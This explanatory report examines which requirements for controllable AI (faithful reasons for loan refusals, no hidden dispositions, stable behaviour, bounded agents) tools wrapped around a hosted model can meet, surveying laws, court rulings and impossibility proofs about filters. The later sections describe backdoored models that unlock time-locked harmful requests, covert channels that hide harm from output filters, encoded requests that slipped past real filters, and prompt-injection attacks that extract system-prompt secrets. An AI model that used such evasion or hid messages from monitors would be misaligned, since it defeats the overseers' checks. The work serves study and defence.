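# Which requirements for controllable AI cannot be met by tools built around the model?

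## What can a layer built around a model see and change?

A large language model takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Most companies that build on such a model don't train or run it themselves. They send text over the internet to a firm that does, and they get text back. Control software sold for use around that exchange screens prompts and replies, stops an AI agent before it does something forbidden, keeps logs, and assembles evidence for auditors. Companies buy it to meet the demands of regulators and customers, and some of those demands concern the model itself.

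The developer trains the model. If it also serves the model to customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, it is their provider. The deployer uses the model in its own product or decisions and is responsible for the result. A tool vendor sells wrappers, meaning software outside the model that filters, records, tests or restricts its inputs and outputs without changing the model. One firm can hold several of these roles. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out models and sells filters for them.

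A lender might use a hosted model to assess loan applications. An agent, meaning a model that can operate other software, asks applicants for missing documents and drafts the decisions. The lender has four needs, some legal and some commercial. When it turns an applicant down, it must name the factors that actually caused the decision. It needs good reason to be confident that the model has no hidden disposition, such as a tendency to mark down a certain kind of applicant under conditions that never came up in testing. The model must behave in June as it did when the lender tested it in January, even if the provider has changed something in between. And the agent must stay within its authority, including when it takes a series of steps that each look harmless on their own.

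### What there is to observe

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every user. It combines the prompt with these weights through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every prompt. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that anyone can download. They took 4,096 activations per prompt from its final layer, and a small classifier using only these could identify most of the harmful prompts.

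The model's last step gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one. Some providers return the logarithm of the chosen token's probability, called the log probability, along with the text. It can hold information that the text lacks. Suppose the model answers "approve" for two applicants, with a probability of 0.99 for one and 0.51 for the other. The replies are identical, but the log probabilities, −0.01 and −0.67, show that the second approval was close to a coin toss. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, called raw reasoning.

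An outsider's access level is whatever it can read or touch among these things.

| Access level | What the outsider gets | Auditors' term | Open to a customer of a closed, hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and replies | Black-box | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Log probabilities with the text | Gray-box | Depends on the model and its settings |
| Raw reasoning | The full working-out before the answer | Gray-box | No, at most a summary |
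| Internal activations | Intermediate results for each prompt | Gray-box if partial, white-box if full | No |
| Weights | The model itself, to run, inspect or retrain | White-box | No |
| Training records | Training data, methods, internal test results | Outside-the-box | Only what the developer publishes |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms "black-box", "white-box" and "outside-the-box", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" for access between black-box and white-box. The rows are not strictly cumulative. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor with the weights, the training procedure and the source code typically still lacks the training data.

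The lender is mostly limited to the top row. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the log-probability settings whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI returns only an optional summary of the reasoning and, in some configurations, an encrypted copy that the customer can pass back but can't read. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary of Claude's reasoning, and the newer Claude models omit that summary unless the customer asks for it.

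Outside evaluators sometimes get more access, though *Frontier AI Auditing* describes their access as often black-box and always at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a top tier in which evaluators have access to full activations and can retrain the model, over more than 20 business days. It calls that arrangement experimental.

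Access to the model's text alone is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because the answers show how the system would behave in practice. That seems right as long as the tested system is the one in use and behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Four kinds of wrapper

Input and output filters are the most familiar kind of layer. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the steps in one commercial product. The filter first checks the prompt against every policy the customer has switched on. If the prompt fails, the user gets a prewritten message and the service discards the model's output. If it passes, the filter checks the reply too, then lets it through unchanged, replaces it with the prewritten message, or masks the sensitive parts. The policies can cover harmful content, forbidden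 topics, particular words, personal data, claims that a source document doesn't support, and breaches of logical rules.

A filter could mask another customer's account number in the lender's decision letter, or catch a figure that appears nowhere in the file, but it cannot find out why the model scored the applicant low. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the checks exclude reasoning content, and Khatri and colleagues point out that external guard models in general receive only inputs and outputs. Filters also judge wording better than actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that wipes a computer's disk, which Llama Guard, a widely used filter model, judges by the surrounding text without considering that the command can't be undone. Many filters are also models themselves. AWS updates the ones behind its product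 automatically and advises customers to keep testing, so the lender's wrapper can change even when its model doesn't.

A tool-call gateway controls an agent's actions. An agent affects the world only by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, open a file or pay out money, and the gateway sits between the agent and those tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* assumes that customers should treat the model as untrusted. The gateway receives the tool's name, the call's arguments and the user's identity, and blocks every call unless a rule permits it. Administrators write these rules in Cedar, a language that software can check for contradictions. The gateway can also remove forbidden tools from the list the agent receives.

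The lender might allow its agent to request documents only for open applications, and never to release funds. If a rule depends on the user's identity, the gateway gets that identity from a login credential that the model can't alter. Other facts come from the model's own call. If the agent fills in an applicant's income, the gateway can reject a number outside a set range, but it can't check whether the number is true. It also can't see the reasoning behind a call or anything the agent does without going through the gateway.

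Some gateways use more context. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each proposed action against the state of the company's records, the agent's earlier actions and what the user has already been shown. Its policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. LEANGUARD comes with a proof that an action goes ahead only if the policy allows it.

Logging and evaluation platforms collect prompts, replies and tool calls, and run test sets against the model. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, for instance, its gateway logs every decision it makes. Gartner's *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (2026) treats these products as a separate category and attributes demand for them to the fact that the same application can behave differently from one run to the next. These platforms affect later replies, once somebody has read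 the results and changed a prompt or switched models, but they don't alter the reply the user is reading. The lender could rerun the same 500 old loan applications every week to look for shifts in the results, but it would have to guess at the cause of any shift it found.

Governance software is the furthest removed from the model. It receives descriptions of the company's AI systems, their owners, the rules that apply and the evidence other tools have produced. It mostly changes paperwork and procedure, such as whether a system may launch without a sign-off. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) lists an inventory of AI systems, risk and compliance features and evidence collection among the things to look for. It also includes run-time policy enforcement, so the category overlaps with filters and gateways. Microsoft's *Introducing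 the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) combines nearly all of these functions, with interception of each action, human approvals, a kill switch, and reports that map the results to regulations.

Gartner, which advises both buyers and sellers of AI governance software, forecast in February 2026 that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030, which implies growth of at least 19% a year. The forecast probably leaves out much of what companies spend on wrappers, since Gartner covers evaluation platforms separately and cloud companies bundle filters with other services.

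### When a wrapper satisfies a requirement

A wrapper satisfies a requirement if the combined system meets it no matter what the model inside does. A filter that has caught every improper letter so far hasn't passed this test, because next month's model might phrase one in a way the filter misses.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, formalizes the idea for agents. A gate is sound if, for every possible stream of proposed actions, the actions that go ahead are safe. A gate that blocks everything is also sound, so Ray adds a second condition, transparency, which requires the gate to let a stream of actions through unaltered if it breaks no rule. A guard, meaning any program that decides whether to pass or block an output, is exact if it is both sound and transparent.

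Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and moves money. A gate can exactly check a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by adding up amounts, and it can exactly check that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access. It can't exactly check a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, because a classifier first has to decide whether a text contains personal data, and classifiers make mistakes. In the lender's case, a wrapper can satisfy "no more than three document requests per applicant", but it can only make breaches of "no letter may hint at an applicant's health" rarer.

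### Impossible, out of reach, or expensive

The claim that an outside tool can't do something may mean that no such tool could do it in principle, that none could with the current level of access, or that doing it would take too many resources. People often confuse these meanings, but each calls for a different response.

Ray gives a clear example of a requirement that one kind of tool cannot meet even in principle. A gate that rules on each action before it happens cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without interfering with well-behaved agents. The gate can't recall a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment would obstruct an agent that was about to confirm. A bigger budget doesn't solve this, but a mechanism that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives does. Changing the rule also works. If the lender wants reasons to follow every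 refusal, it can instead forbid refusals that arrive without reasons, which a gate can check. Impossibility proofs, including those about external filters, apply only to a stated class of tools.

When a requirement cannot be met at a given access level, the reason is missing information. Ray shows that, for a single decision based on a given body of information, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of wrongful blocks, which no rule or combination of tools using the same information can beat. Richer information never makes that limit worse and sometimes improves it. The lender with two identical "approve" replies faces this limit because the text doesn't show which approval was confident and which was a coin toss.

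The layer could, however, estimate the second applicant's chance of approval by repeating the question, though this would take many more calls to the service. If the service draws a fresh answer each time, a hundred repeats would give an estimate of about 51%, give or take 5 points.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this kind of trade-off by training neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how deep into a model the auditor could read, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which is close to what a lender would want to know about its approvals. Access was decisive for detecting a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other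 input. When the auditor had to spot lies by large language models, the first hidden layer it could read was crucial, while extra queries and computing power helped modestly.

The first two tasks used small classifiers with few input features, so the rates of exchange may not hold for a model like GPT-6. Goyal and colleagues also note that other methods might do better with the same resources, so an auditor network's failure when given only text doesn't prove that text is insufficient.

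### Four remedies

Wrapping the model is one of four ways to meet a requirement. Another is to give the lender, or an auditor acting for it, deeper access to something further down the table. A third, which can leave access as it is, is for the provider to commit to keeping a version unchanged, announcing changes in advance, or taking responsibility for certain failures. The fourth is to train the model to have the required property, for example so that its stated reasons match the ones that drove its answer.

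The remedies differ in who has to act. The lender can install a wrapper on its own, but it has to negotiate with the developer for access and commitments, and a single customer may have little bargaining power. The lender has even less influence over training, because the developer trains one model for all its customers, although some developers let a customer adjust a copy. The remedies also support each other. For example, the lender can put more trust in a promise to keep a version fixed if it reruns its own tests on that version every week.

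## Which controllability requirements do laws and buyers impose?

American and European law both come close to requiring a lender that turns someone down to give the factors that actually decided the case, which a tool built around the model may be unable to supply. The lender's other three needs have less support in law. Most of the related duties call for instructions, testing, monitoring or a person who can step in, and a company can arrange those without seeing inside the model. Several rules require safeguards against particular kinds of misbehaviour, but none requires proof that a model has no hidden disposition.

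### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those that judge a person's creditworthiness. Articles 13, 14 and 15 set requirements for the "provider", the firm that sells such a system or puts it into use under its own name. The provider need not be the company that supplies the model, so "system maker" is a clearer name for the role. If a lender builds a loan assessor on GPT-6, the lender will normally be responsible for the assessment under these articles, although OpenAI trained the model.

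These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley, a law firm, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the lender's and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

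According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the market before these rules start to apply to it is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The lender could launch in November 2027 and stay exempt as long as the system's design doesn't change substantially. But replacing the underlying model might count as a substantial modification, and the model's provider may retire the old model even if the lender isn't ready to switch.

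### Reasons for refusing one applicant

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, has required American creditors to explain refusals since the 1970s. A creditor must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor can't leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would find it odd. Good records don't excuse a letter that names the wrong factors. These requirements come close to defining a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that caused the output.

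The duty still does not cover the model's inner workings. A creditor may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, creditors that use scoring systems can also choose the reasons in more than one way. For example, they can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the biggest shortfalls. That works for a scorecard, which awards points for each factor separately. A language model that reads the whole file awards no such points, and the commentary provides no method for it.

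In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said that creditors can't use a model if they can't give accurate reasons for its refusals. The bureau added that explanation software often only approximates a model, so creditors have to be able to check the approximation. The circular interprets Regulation B, so the bureau could withdraw it without changing the regulation, and a refusal letter that names the wrong factor would still break the rule.

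In Europe the strongest duty comes from data protection law. Since 2018, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company decides about them solely by automated means. The rule can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving it draws strongly on it.

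In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice settled much of what the applicant can ask for. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When the customer asked for the logic behind the assessment, the scoring company supplied information that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the formula, the value it gave the customer on each factor, and a year's worth of scores produced by the same rule.

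The judges in Luxembourg ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data, however complex the calculation. The company also had to explain the difference between the result it had reported and the one behind the refusal. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow them. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

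That last point favours wrappers, because the lender can raise the income figure in an applicant's file, run the file through the model again and see whether the answer changes, without access to the model's internals. But the judges left the choice to the Austrian court, and the case concerned a score built from items like date of birth, address and sex. They haven't ruled on a language model reading pages of free text. An applicant could still argue that a what-if answer doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied".

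The judgment also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to show it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A lender using a hosted model may have nothing to show, because the secrets belong to the model provider and the lender never received them.

The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the role that a high-risk system played in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions people make based on a system's output, unless other EU law already gives the same right. It seems to require less than the GDPR does. A lender could say that the model scored the file, a loan officer reviewed the score, and the main elements were income and existing debt. Those statements must be true, but they only have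 to describe the lender's decision, not how the model reached its score.

The postponement may not cover this right. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the right's start date as 2 August 2026, while the same site lists the later dates for Articles 13 and 15. Article 86 is also in a different chapter of the Act, so a cautious lender would assume that it already applies.

The European Commission's *Article 13* is mostly about documentation, but it also requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's maker must supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain an output. A system without such features doesn't breach the requirement for instructions, though it could still fail the general transparency requirement. How much transparency is enough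 will depend partly on the delayed standards.

### Hidden dispositions

Somebody who tampers with training data can plant a tendency in a model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Under cybersecurity, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires system makers to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or on components that someone else trained. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to the lender's second need, but the requirement covers only attacks, and a model can also pick up a bad tendency from data that nobody tampered with. The requirement also sets no level of confidence that the measures must reach. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on both subjects.

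The rules for developers apply more directly to the model itself. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the large-scale risks they find. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. A wrapper bought by a customer can't fulfill either duty. But a developer could comply with both laws by testing thoroughly and reporting that it found nothing, even if its model had a disposition that the tests missed.

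Another EU rule is based on results and has applied only since 2 December 2026. The Omnibus bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Cooley explains that the ban can cover a system not intended for this purpose if its design or training makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks adequate safeguards. Under the Omnibus's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. The rule does not specify whether a firm must put safeguards around the model or train it differently, and it does not require the firm to eliminate the risk.

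### A model that changes after the sale

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but allows its behaviour to change in other ways. For example, an update could make the lender's model stricter with the self-employed and more generous to pensioners without changing its overall accuracy. Article 13 requires the instructions to list any changes the system maker planned when it first checked that the system complied, and to cover maintenance, including software updates.

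Both duties fall on the system maker, which in the lender's case doesn't control the model. The lender can comply by retesting the system often, which a wrapper can do, and taking it out of use when it falls below the declared accuracy. Neither article requires the model's provider to keep an old version running or to tell the lender about every change, so the lender has to get those commitments by contract.

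The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes firms liable for some of the harm their bad updates cause. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It now loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update that safety required. Written procedures are no defence if the product was defective. But the directive compensates people only for injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so the lender's applicants can't use it to claim for a refused loan, which is a purely financial loss.

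American bank regulators have moved away from detailed expectations. Since 2011, banks had followed SR 11-7, a guidance letter on managing the risks of their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies and numbered SR 26-2, replaces it. Some of the new text would suit the lender: it acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still counts understanding a vendor model's design and development data as sound practice, along with continued monitoring.

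None of that applies to the lender's model, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also unenforceable by its own terms, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices. But a bank can't cite SR 26-2 when it asks a provider for deeper access.

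### Stopping an agent

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and halt the system "in a safe state". The system maker can build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

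A trained employee and a tool-call gateway with a stop button would cover much of this without access to the model. Written procedures alone wouldn't be enough, because the stop has to work. Reaching a safe state may be the hardest part for an agent. If a loan officer stops the lender's agent halfway through a file, the applicant might already have received a refusal but never get the reasons.

Article 14's general aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't mention series of steps that are harmless individually but harmful together. A regulator could use the general aim to criticise a lender whose officer watched actions one at a time and missed the pattern, but the lender would have a good reply if it had taken proportionate measures.

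### Buyers and insurers

Private and government buyers can require more than the law does. A July 2025 US executive order comes close to a contract term on hidden dispositions. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers haven't intentionally encoded partisan or ideological judgments in the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke this requirement, the supplier may have to pay for the model's removal.

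The order accepts evidence that is much weaker than the term itself. Suppliers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a user's request), specifications and test results. The order tells agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. The term also covers only what a developer did on purpose, so a slant the developer didn't know about wouldn't violate it.

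Insurers have mostly not said what makes a model controllable. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that remove injury or damage arising from generative AI from a business's general liability cover. The exclusions apply whether or not a lender can explain its model's output or keep the model's version fixed, so the lender has a reason to buy other cover but no particular reason to buy a better-controlled model.

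The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic went furthest in challenging a provider's power over its own model. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, began requiring AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

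On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case depended on a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk to include the danger that someone could "manipulate" how a product is built or run in a way that blocks its use. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, partly through training, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had added to the department's doubts.

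Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". The department's requirement goes beyond the lender's wish for a model that stays the same from January to June. A promise to freeze one version wouldn't have reassured a buyer that also needs the next one. A wrapper wouldn't have either, because it can block what a model does but can't make the model do a task it refuses.

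The ruling's reach is uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticises the majority for not requiring a bad motive (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception, which wouldn't include a supplier that openly enforces its contract. A federal judge in California had already ruled for Anthropic in August over a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. Anthropic has asked all the appeals court's judges to reconsider the ruling against it (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

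The majority also gave the department considerable deference because national security was at stake. An ordinary company suing its supplier wouldn't get that deference. Anthropic openly acknowledged the restrictions in dispute, and the department wanted a contract without them. The court set no test by which another developer could show that its model has no hidden restrictions.

### How far the duties reach

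The argument that the law already requires what tools built around the model can't provide is strongest for rules on explaining credit refusals. If no outside method can find the reasons a language model actually used, these tools clearly can't meet Regulation B. Whether they can meet the GDPR depends on whether courts accept what-if answers for such models. Other laws are better read as requiring less than a faithful account of the model, at least until the European standards define words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently" more exactly.

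A dash in the table means that the rule has no specific demand on that point.

| Rule | Who must comply, and from when | Reasons for one output | Hidden dispositions | Stable behaviour | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | System makers; December 2027 or August 2028 | Output that deployers can interpret | – | Instructions cover planned changes and updates | Instructions cover human oversight |
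| AI Act, Article 14 | System makers, with some measures left to deployers; same dates | Staff can interpret output correctly | Staff can spot anomalies | – | Staff can override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 15 | System makers; same dates | – | Measures against data and model poisoning, where appropriate | Consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers; August 2026 unless the postponement covers it | The system's role and the decision's main elements | – | – | – |
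| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models; August 2025 | – | Testing and risk reduction | – | – |
| AI Act, new bans | Mainly system makers; December 2026 | – | Adequate safeguards against two kinds of output | – | – |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Firms that make automated decisions about people; 2018 | The procedure and principles actually applied | – | – | – |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers; products marketed after 9 December 2026 | – | – | Liability for some harm from defective or missing updates | – |
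| California's frontier AI act | Developers of frontier models; January 2026 | – | Reports of some incidents of deception | – | – |
| Regulation B | US creditors; 1970s | The specific principal reasons | – | – | – |
| SR 26-2 | Nobody, for generative or agentic AI | – | – | – | – |
| July 2025 executive order | Suppliers of language models to US agencies | – | No intentionally encoded partisan judgments | – | – |
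| 2018 supply-chain law, as applied to Anthropic | Suppliers that the department designates | – | – | The provider's power over new versions can justify exclusion | – |
| Verisk's optional exclusions | Businesses whose insurers adopt them; January 2026 | – | – | – | – |

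## What do the impossibility proofs about external filters show?

Since July 2025, four papers have offered proofs that filters and other guardrails around a model can't be perfect. Some people take these proofs to mean that safety has to come from the model itself. The proofs support that conclusion in a few cases, mainly where a filter has less computing time than the model or lacks a secret that the model has. Other limits exist because no algorithm could correctly apply the rule the filter is meant to enforce, and a retrained model would have the same limits.

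### Filters with less time than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a company that puts a filter in front of a model it doesn't trust. While building the filter, the company can try as many prompts on the model as it likes. Once in use, the filter must classify each prompt with much less computation than the model spends on an answer. They think this limit on computation is realistic because a company with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter to do the model's job, and would still need some way to check the filter.

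Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. Each step of the computation needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. Whoever makes the puzzle knows a shortcut and can make it quickly.

Let G be a source of varied, harmless prompts, and let t be a number of steps that the model has time for and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a second source of prompts, G′, and a model, M′, that fit together badly. M′ treats prompts from G almost exactly as an ordinary model would. Each prompt from G′ contains a locked harmful request, which M′ opens and obeys. For every filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1,

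Pr[filter blocks a prompt from G′] ≈ Pr[filter blocks a prompt from G].

Such a filter can block the harmful prompts only by blocking harmless ones at nearly the same rate. To do better, it would have to get information about a puzzle's contents without solving it, which the puzzle's design prevents. Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles are secure, but cryptographers have long believed they are.

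M′ searches every prompt for a locked request and carries out any it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography often look artificial until someone exploits them. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that let a thief take more than $60 million in 2016.

The theorem proves that models like M′ exist, but not that GPT-6 is one. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overextends the result by applying it to any filter-based system. Still, M′ looks normal on ordinary prompts, so a company can't rule out that its model is one of these just by using it. The gap in computing power between filters and models also matters in real products. Quanta reports that researchers got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok by encoding requests so that the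 models could decode them but their filters couldn't.

The proof doesn't apply to a filter that has as much computing time as the model. To get such a filter, the lender could pay for a second large model to read every prompt, which might double its bill. Giving a copy of the weights to a filter with less time than the model wouldn't help, because M′ contains no secret information and the filter would still have to solve the puzzle.

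Access to the model's weights matters more in two further theorems, in which the attacker and the model cooperate. Either they share a secret key, or the attacker encrypts requests with a public key and the model holds the matching private key. No filter that runs in a feasible time can then detect the harmful prompts, even if it is more powerful than the model, but someone who could find the key in the weights could decrypt them. Both theorems assume that the model has a back door, which is a much stronger assumption than that a filter has too little time.

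### Harm that a filter can't see in the answer

An output filter receives both the prompt and the answer, so it has more information than a filter that checks only the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that it can still fail, even if it has more computing time than the model. They use a function H to score the harm of each answer z, where H(z) = 0 means that z is harmless. H represents what happens in the world once somebody has the answer, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

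The theorem states that for any model M and any harm function H, there is another model M′ and another function H′ such that H′ rates the answers of M′ as harmful, H′ and H agree on almost all of M's answers, and no feasible filter can tell the answers of M′ from those of M. In the proof, M′ hides a message in an ordinary-looking answer and locks it with a puzzle. H′ unlocks the message and scores the answer by the message's content. The puzzle takes too long for any practical filter to solve.

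The proof therefore changes the standard of harm along with the model. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) describe M′ and H′ as communicating through a covert channel that the filter can't detect. They also point out that a harm function that a program could compute would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, and their theorem is about cases where it isn't. One of their examples is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

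The lender has both kinds of problem. A program can check a letter for another customer's account number. But if the model drafts a lending policy that will shut out a group of applicants two years later, a program may have no sign of this to look for. Retraining doesn't obviously solve this, because a developer who trains a model by scoring its answers would have the same trouble telling M′ from M.

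### Rules that no algorithm can apply

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) sets no time limit on the guard but requires that it always reach a verdict. The paper treats a policy as a set B of forbidden outputs. B is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given text is in B. A model is "full" if it can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. An exact guard blocks everything in B and nothing else.

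Their central theorem is that, for a full model,

an exact guard for B exists ⇔ B is decidable.

If B is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a text w is forbidden. They run the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another until it produces w. The search always ends because the model is full. They then give the guard w and the prompt that produced it. An exact guard is right about every possible output, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides B. If B is undecidable, no such algorithm exists, so no exact guard exists either.

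Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable. If the lender forbids its letters to contain "guaranteed approval", a program can check each letter by reading it once. It can also check more elaborate rules, such as a ban on "approved" unless the next words are "subject to checks".

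Rules about what a program will do are different. Suppose the lender's agent writes small programs, and the lender forbids any program that would ever delete an applicant's file. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P without touching any files and then deletes a file. The new program breaks the rule if P eventually finishes, and obeys it if P runs forever. A guard that judged every program correctly could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. (Stopping the deletion when the program attempts it is a different and easier job.)

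The lender can avoid the problem by accepting only programs that must finish within a number of steps that the guard can work out from their text. The guard can then run each one in isolation and see what it does. This stricter rule also makes the guard reject some harmless programs.

Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they aren't full. A length limit makes the number of forbidden outputs finite, so in principle an exact guard could list them all, though the list would be enormous. Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. This doesn't rule out an exact guard for a particular system, or even show that one would require a lot of computation.

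In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a decidable rule under attack. They put three secrets in the standing instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an automated attacker tried to extract them in rounds of ten attempts. A short program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions prevented any leak in 15,000 attacks. Other defences did much worse. A filter on incoming prompts, which combined fixed patterns with a Gemini-based classifier, had a critical leak in round 39. Telling the model never to reveal credentials worked until round 49.

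Most of the paper's authors list addresses at Swept AI, and the paper recommends that company's tools for checking such defences. The scoring also favoured the output filter. It counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions, so both the scorer and the filter would have missed a secret revealed in some other form. The test is therefore better evidence that a program can block replies containing specified text than that the secrets were safe.

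### Filters that rewrite prompts

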